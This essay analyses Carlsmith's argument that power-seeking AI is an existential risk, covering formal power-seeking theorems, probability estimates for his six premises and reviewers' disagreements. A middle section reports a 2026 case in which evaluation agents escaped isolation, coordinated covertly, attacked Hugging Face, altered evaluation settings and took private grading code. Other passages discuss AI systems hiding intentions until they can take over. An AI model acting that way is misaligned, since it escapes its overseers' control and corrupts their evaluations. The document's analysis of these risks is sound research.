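One objection is that the theorems support the wrong claim. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it was trying to do so. An agent that gains POWER is only better placed to achieve its goals, and its goal might be to save the whales. This objection is fair against anyone who treats the theorems as a complete argument for catastrophe. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who first assumes that a system's objectives are problematic and then argues that it will seek power.

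Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. With nine such states and independent random rewards, for example, Dreamland's POWER would be 9/10, more than the 3/4 for the state with three outcomes. Developers could then make an AI safe just by telling it about Dreamland.

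A defender of the theorems would presumably reply that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally because they are so similar. But then the number of states isn't a good guide to what the agent would do, which undermines the argument about shutdown too. This is probably the most damaging of the three objections, because it shows that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, and the mathematics doesn't determine which division is right.

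Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean this person nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts creates many more permutations that favour crime, without making crime any more likely. We would need to know about an AI's training to know which values it might easily have had, and Turner's model doesn't include training.

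It is harder to say how much this objection helps the sceptic. Showing that the count of permutations is not a probability doesn't establish that training will reliably produce good values. Carlsmith's reasons for concern about training, such as flawed stand-ins for what developers want, don't depend on the theorems, so the objection doesn't affect them.

Turner, whom Carlsmith cites for a formal version of the argument, has also moved away from this approach and now thinks that reasoning about optimal policies was a mistake. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argues that there is no good evidence or argument that future language models will pose an existential risk without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. Turner still worries about people building agents and giving them large projects, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, misuse by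 states, and power and wealth shifting to opaque automated systems and their owners.

### Tarsney's more general model

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, and tries to state it without some of Turner's assumptions. Earlier theorems assumed that an agent adds up rewards over time, and made substantial assumptions about its environment. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which an agent passes through a series of choices and chance events to a final outcome. The agent's goals are the utilities it assigns to the possible outcomes. He still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, an assumption Carlsmith tries not to rely on.

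Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by treating its utilities as random. No outcome is more likely than any other to get a high value, and no set of values is ruled out in advance. Roughly, something is a convergent instrumental goal if an agent with random goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney proposes several definitions of power in this framework and argues that power is a convergent instrumental goal under each, though to different degrees.

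Tarsney also proves that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face, which limits how well such goals can predict its choices. Suppose an AI could take control of either a port, which would help it move goods, or a newspaper, which would help it persuade people. If we don't know what the AI wants, there may be no fact about which would give it more power in a sense that would help us predict its choice. The result suggests that even a more careful definition than Carlsmith's would not always settle whether a rich agent has more power than a well-connected one.

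The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An option that would let an agent bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent's goals, because it includes every outcome the others make possible.

This helps Carlsmith most with a system that could realistically take over the world, the case in which permanent disempowerment is easiest to imagine. It helps much less with the systems in his fourth premise, which might together do a trillion dollars of damage while each chose among modest and quite different kinds of influence. Tarsney does not defend the full argument for catastrophe. He thinks it is unclear whether developers will find it hard to train undesirable tendencies out of AI agents.

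### Classifying behaviour without a number

The best argument for keeping the concept informal is that people can often recognise power-seeking without measuring power. A court can decide whether a cashier stole from the till without a theory of wealth. Calculating POWER for a real AI system would require listing the relevant states of the world, working out how every action changes them, and choosing a distribution of goals. Each step would be more controversial than the judgement that breaking into a computer is a way of gaining power.

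They would also have to choose among formal measures, which can give different results. An older measure, empowerment, depends on how much an agent's actions can affect what it observes a fixed number of steps later. Turner and colleagues describe two environments with equal empowerment, although the agent can control an intermediate state and a later one independently in only one of them. They prefer POWER because it gives the more intuitive answer, so they still judge formal measures by the informal concept.

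A case from July 2026 makes a good test. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code from the company's own research computers.

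Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking has three parts:

- **Active efforts to gain or maintain power.** The agents clearly meet this condition. Carlsmith's examples include hacking, gaining unauthorised sources of information, and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. Knowing how one test is scored is not power in his sense, because it serves very few goals, but access to other people's computers serves a great many. As with the grid controller that hacks into other computers, the aim is narrow but the means is broadly useful.
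- **Behaviour that the designers did not intend.** The agents almost certainly meet this one too. The evaluation was a test of hacking skill, so OpenAI did intend the agents to attack *something*. But it also intended to keep them isolated, and it did not intend them to attack another company or change the evaluation's settings.
- **Problems with the system's objectives.** This is much harder to settle. If the agents cared about their score more than about doing the task as intended, their objectives were flawed. If they were trying to do what OpenAI wanted and wrongly believed that the attack was within the rules, the failure looks more like the stock trader's bad guess about a share price. The 700 agents may not all have had the same reason, and some may simply have joined in with what the others were doing.

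METR's finding about motive makes flawed objectives the more likely explanation, since an agent with no interest in its score would have little reason to work so hard to learn how the scoring worked. But Carlsmith has no rigorous way to settle such questions, and a measure of power would not provide one. POWER could at best describe how much the agents gained by breaking in, not what they wanted, because the formula averages over possible goals and doesn't identify the one an agent has.

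OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Carlsmith uses the same term for misaligned power-seeking in relatively weak systems, and warns that developers may respond by correcting the behaviour but not the objective. For example, if they penalise a system for lying, it may learn only to avoid lies that they would detect. Similarly, better isolation might stop agents from attacking another company without weakening their pursuit of a high score.

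The informal definition is less useful for judging *how much* power a system has gained. It gives no way to tell whether 700 agents inside another company's systems are closer to disempowering humanity than one agent with a hidden copy of itself. Tarsney's result is a reason to doubt that a formal measure could always settle such comparisons either.

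## Whether loosely defined premises can carry probabilities

Carlsmith offers no way to measure how much power a system has, but he attaches a probability to each of his six premises. These probabilities are credences, meaning his own degrees of belief. Since each premise assumes the earlier ones are true, the running product in the table is his probability that every premise up to that point will be true by 2070.

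| Premise | Credence | Running product | Carlsmith's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Planning and strategic awareness are probably necessary or very helpful for many tasks people want AI to do |
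| 3. Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | Objectives are hard to control, but training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
| 4. Misaligned power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Less responsible actors will probably use risky systems, and others will feel pressure to follow |
| 5. It permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Things would look dire after so much damage, but people might still regain control |
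| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Permanent, unintended disempowerment would very probably ruin most of the future's potential value |

Carlsmith rounds the total to 5%. Even his figure for premise 1 is based partly on forecasts of other milestones, which are defined differently. A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra put the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, at more than 65%. He also cites a survey that asked experts how likely machines were to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. Their median answer was over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording of the question. The same experts gave only a 3% or 10% chance of the full automation of labour by then, although the two milestones sound nearly identical.

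The total is also unstable. It ranges from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith enters low and high estimates for the premises, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind. In a version with three premises, he gave 65% to APS systems being possible, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to misaligned systems then causing an existential catastrophe, which again comes to about 5%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the table because this version doesn't assume strong incentives.

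In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his overall probability to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises. Setting premises 1 and 2 to 100% would have raised his 2021 figure only to 9.9%. So he had probably raised his probability for at least one later premise, unless he was adding more for scenarios the premises don't cover.

### Dollars as a substitute for a measure of power

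Premises 1 and 2 use the concept of power only to pick out the relevant systems. A forecaster could replace it with a list of tasks, such as hacking and scientific research, and lose fairly little. Premise 3 requires people to recognise power-seeking, which they can often do without measuring it. Premises 4 and 5 depend on how much happens. Carlsmith uses an amount of money for premise 4 and an extreme outcome for premise 5, in which nearly everyone loses power permanently. Premise 6 starts from that outcome.

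For comparison, Carlsmith notes that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The threshold gives forecasters something more definite than "high-impact", but it measures harm, and a system can gain power without doing much harm. Carlsmith points out that an AI could gain most of its power peacefully, for example by selling useful services, and that a misaligned system might behave well for a long time after deployment because trying to take over early would be too risky. The damage could then stay near zero until the system was ready.

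Carlsmith's overall probability still includes such a takeover, because the disempowerment of humanity would itself do more than a trillion dollars of damage. But the threshold makes the split between premises 4 and 5 somewhat arbitrary. The damage is also added up across incidents, so AI thefts of $25 billion a year would reach the threshold after 40 years. A reader who imagines such thefts could reasonably give premise 4 a high probability and premise 5 a tiny one, while a reader who imagines a single disaster might do neither.

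### Whether multiplying the premises biases the answer

Carlsmith accepts that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, where traders need a rule for deciding who has won. He gives probabilities anyway because he thinks they convey his view better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make productive disagreement easier. He encourages others to make the premises more precise, but warns that very precise versions can leave out relevant scenarios.

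Carlsmith also calls the total a lower bound, because AI could seize power without all six premises being true. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, build one out of scientific curiosity, or lose control of a system that doesn't qualify as APS. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. Rohin Shah also treats the total as a lower bound in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2021). He chose his own probabilities for the premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

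Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, thinks the method makes the estimate much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will assign each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two.

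The premises may have common causes, which is part of the problem. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI, and that each of three failures independently has a 10% chance in a competent world and a 90% chance in an incompetent one. Each failure then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. But the true chance of all three is 36.5%, because after one failure the world is probably incompetent. Someone who took account of this would assign 50% to the first failure, 82% to the second given the first, and 89% to the third given the first two. Carlsmith conditions each premise on the earlier ones, so multiplying his probabilities is valid. Soares doubts that people raise the later probabilities enough.

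Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, makes the related objection that Carlsmith's premises prompt readers to ask whether some particular set of systems will disempower humanity. He would also ask how likely the world is to reach a state where no actor deploys such systems. If that state is hard to reach, very high probabilities may be right for several premises, but people hesitate to give them for fear of sounding overconfident. Carlsmith agrees that such a state matters, but thinks asking about good futures more broadly would bring in too many other issues, such as human misuse of AI.

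In the report, Carlsmith had already listed the danger of multiplying the probabilities of many steps. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replies that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. He gives Soares the example of a forecast that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards get hit by lightning during a shark attack, and says that anyone judging it *should* break it up. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe also has at least three distinct parts: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

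One way to test for the bias is to compare people's overall estimates with the product of their own premises. Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from six, and his actual estimate is higher than either. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave an overall figure of 65%, but his six premises multiply to about 44%. These gaps all fit Soares's objection, though extra routes to catastrophe could explain some of them. They are also far too small to explain the difference between 5% and 77%. (Carlsmith's agreement between his own three-premise and six-premise versions is weaker evidence, because he deliberately tried to keep them consistent.)

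Carlsmith also restated the argument positively, as a list of ways things could turn out fine. Soares replies that this leaves the bias in place, because any one item on the list is still enough for survival. He sketches an argument in which survival requires three conditions to hold: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that people might survive without all three, for example if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. Participants in a discussion in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* thought that Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism, but that simply switching to the opposite structure would also be a mistake.

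Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, criticises such calculations from the other side. Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty about conditional steps spans several orders of magnitude, because a few very pessimistic combinations can pull the average far above the typical result. Someone who considers a 1% risk and a 40% risk equally likely has an average of 20.5%, which matches neither. The average is still the right figure for a bet on whether the catastrophe happens, so Bates's point is more about how to present the uncertainty than about how much risk there is.

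### Whether the reviewers disagree about the world or the words

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities for the premises and published twelve of the reviews. The reviewers included the philosophers Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, as well as Garfinkel, Lifland and Soares. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Carlsmith discusses their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

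| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
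| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Soares's overall figure is more than three million times Thorstad's. The superforecasters' medians for the separate questions multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall figure, though such medians don't have to multiply to the median of the total.

Carlsmith warns in a footnote that people who disagree about a premise "may not have the same thing in mind". There is good evidence that this happened. One superforecaster gave separate forecasts for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them for the public spreadsheet. Lifland and Thorstad both asked for a clearer account of that term, and Garfinkel wrote in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that his summary of the argument involved some "modest re-defining". The superforecasters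 also gave a probability of 80% to APS systems by 2070 but only 40% to AGI (artificial general intelligence) by then. Carlsmith says the two figures are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he leaves open whether the difference justifies such a large gap.

For premises 3 and 4, multiplying the two probabilities can help distinguish real disagreement from different readings of the words. Suppose one reader takes "much harder" in premise 3 to require an enormous difference and another takes it to require a moderate one. The stricter reader should give premise 3 a lower probability but, having assumed an enormous difference, should be more confident of premise 4, so the product may hardly change. Tarsney and Wallace fit this pattern somewhat. They differ by 20 percentage points on premise 3 and by 55 in the opposite direction on premise 4, but their products are 20% and 28.5%. Different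 readings could explain much of this, but the figures don't prove it.

Garfinkel's product of 7.5% and Lifland's of 67.5% can't be reconciled this way, because the two disagree mainly about the world. Garfinkel thinks developers may find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, while Lifland stresses how many actors would have to avoid deploying dangerous systems. Thorstad asks for clearer definitions, but his figures also reflect mainly a disagreement about the world. If he accepted Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, his total would still be only about 0.009%, mainly because he is so sceptical that humanity would be permanently disempowered.

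Soares and Carlsmith have both kinds of disagreement. Soares says he is using his own concept of dangerous AI in place of Carlsmith's APS systems. He means systems that can reason long and deeply enough to design things like lethal nanomachines. He thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, so he expects few warnings on that scale. He also thinks society would waste any warning it got, as he believes it did with Covid-19. Carlsmith finds the Covid-19 example fairly compelling, but points to the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

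Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before humans stop it by turning off the whole internet. He expects a huge backlash, possibly with research bans. Soares agrees that such an event might change people's minds but predicts that it won't happen, because an AI would have to be dangerous enough to do that and still weak enough to lose. Much of their dispute is therefore about how abruptly AI becomes able to overpower everyone. They learned this by discussing a concrete case, and could not have learned it from their probabilities for premise 4, which were 65% and 95%.

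Carlsmith defends his imprecise premises by arguing that one person can keep a single interpretation in mind throughout, and that the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment is less ambiguous than the separate steps. The first point is right, but it helps a person making estimates more than it helps anyone comparing different people's estimates. The second is only partly right. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales holds that people need to work out what human disempowerment means before they can judge how likely a takeover is. Premise 6 also requires a moral judgement. The superforecasters gave it 40%, but Carlsmith is reluctant to defer to them because he regards the question as largely philosophical.

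### Premise 1 in late 2026

Premise 1 was a forecast in 2021, but it is now mostly a question of whether existing systems have the three properties it requires and are affordable to build.

- **Advanced capabilities.** This almost certainly holds. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes current models as "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Carlsmith's definition requires superhuman performance only at *some* tasks that bring significant power.
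- **Agentic planning.** This holds too. The agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in took many coordinated steps towards an end, so it is natural to predict their behaviour by treating them as planners, which is enough for Carlsmith.
- **Strategic awareness.** This probably holds, but it is the hardest to confirm. The agents that tampered with OpenAI's evaluation apparently understood what control of a computer could do for them. It is less clear that they could plan around a human attempt to switch them off about as well as a person could.
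- **Financial feasibility.** OpenAI ran such agents in large numbers for a single evaluation, so cost is plainly not a barrier.

Premise 1 is therefore probably already true, 44 years before its 2070 deadline. The remaining doubt is mostly about how much a system must understand to count as "strategically aware", the term that led one superforecaster to give two answers.

Granting premise 1 and keeping Carlsmith's other 2021 credences raises the total from about 5% to about 8%. Also granting premise 2, which seems reasonable now that companies are building such agents, raises it to about 10%. These are recalculations, not Carlsmith's own estimates. The same step raises Tarsney's total from 3.5% to 6.4%. Wallace's total rises the most, because it was low mainly due to doubt about premise 1. Wallace's remaining figures give about a 17% chance of disempowerment.

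The other credences would probably change, though. When Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40%, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If APS systems arrived within about five years, developers had far less time to prepare, and more years remain before 2070 in which something could go wrong. But the bar for APS systems is low, and it is less alarming if weak systems made premise 1 true than if far more capable ones did. People can also study these systems now, and he expected evidence from real systems to make alignment research more useful.

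Carlsmith's own overall estimate had already passed 10% in 2022. In his 2023 post on the superforecasters, he wrote that their much lower estimates had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he had not moved heavily towards them. He was mostly unpersuaded by their written arguments and unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.
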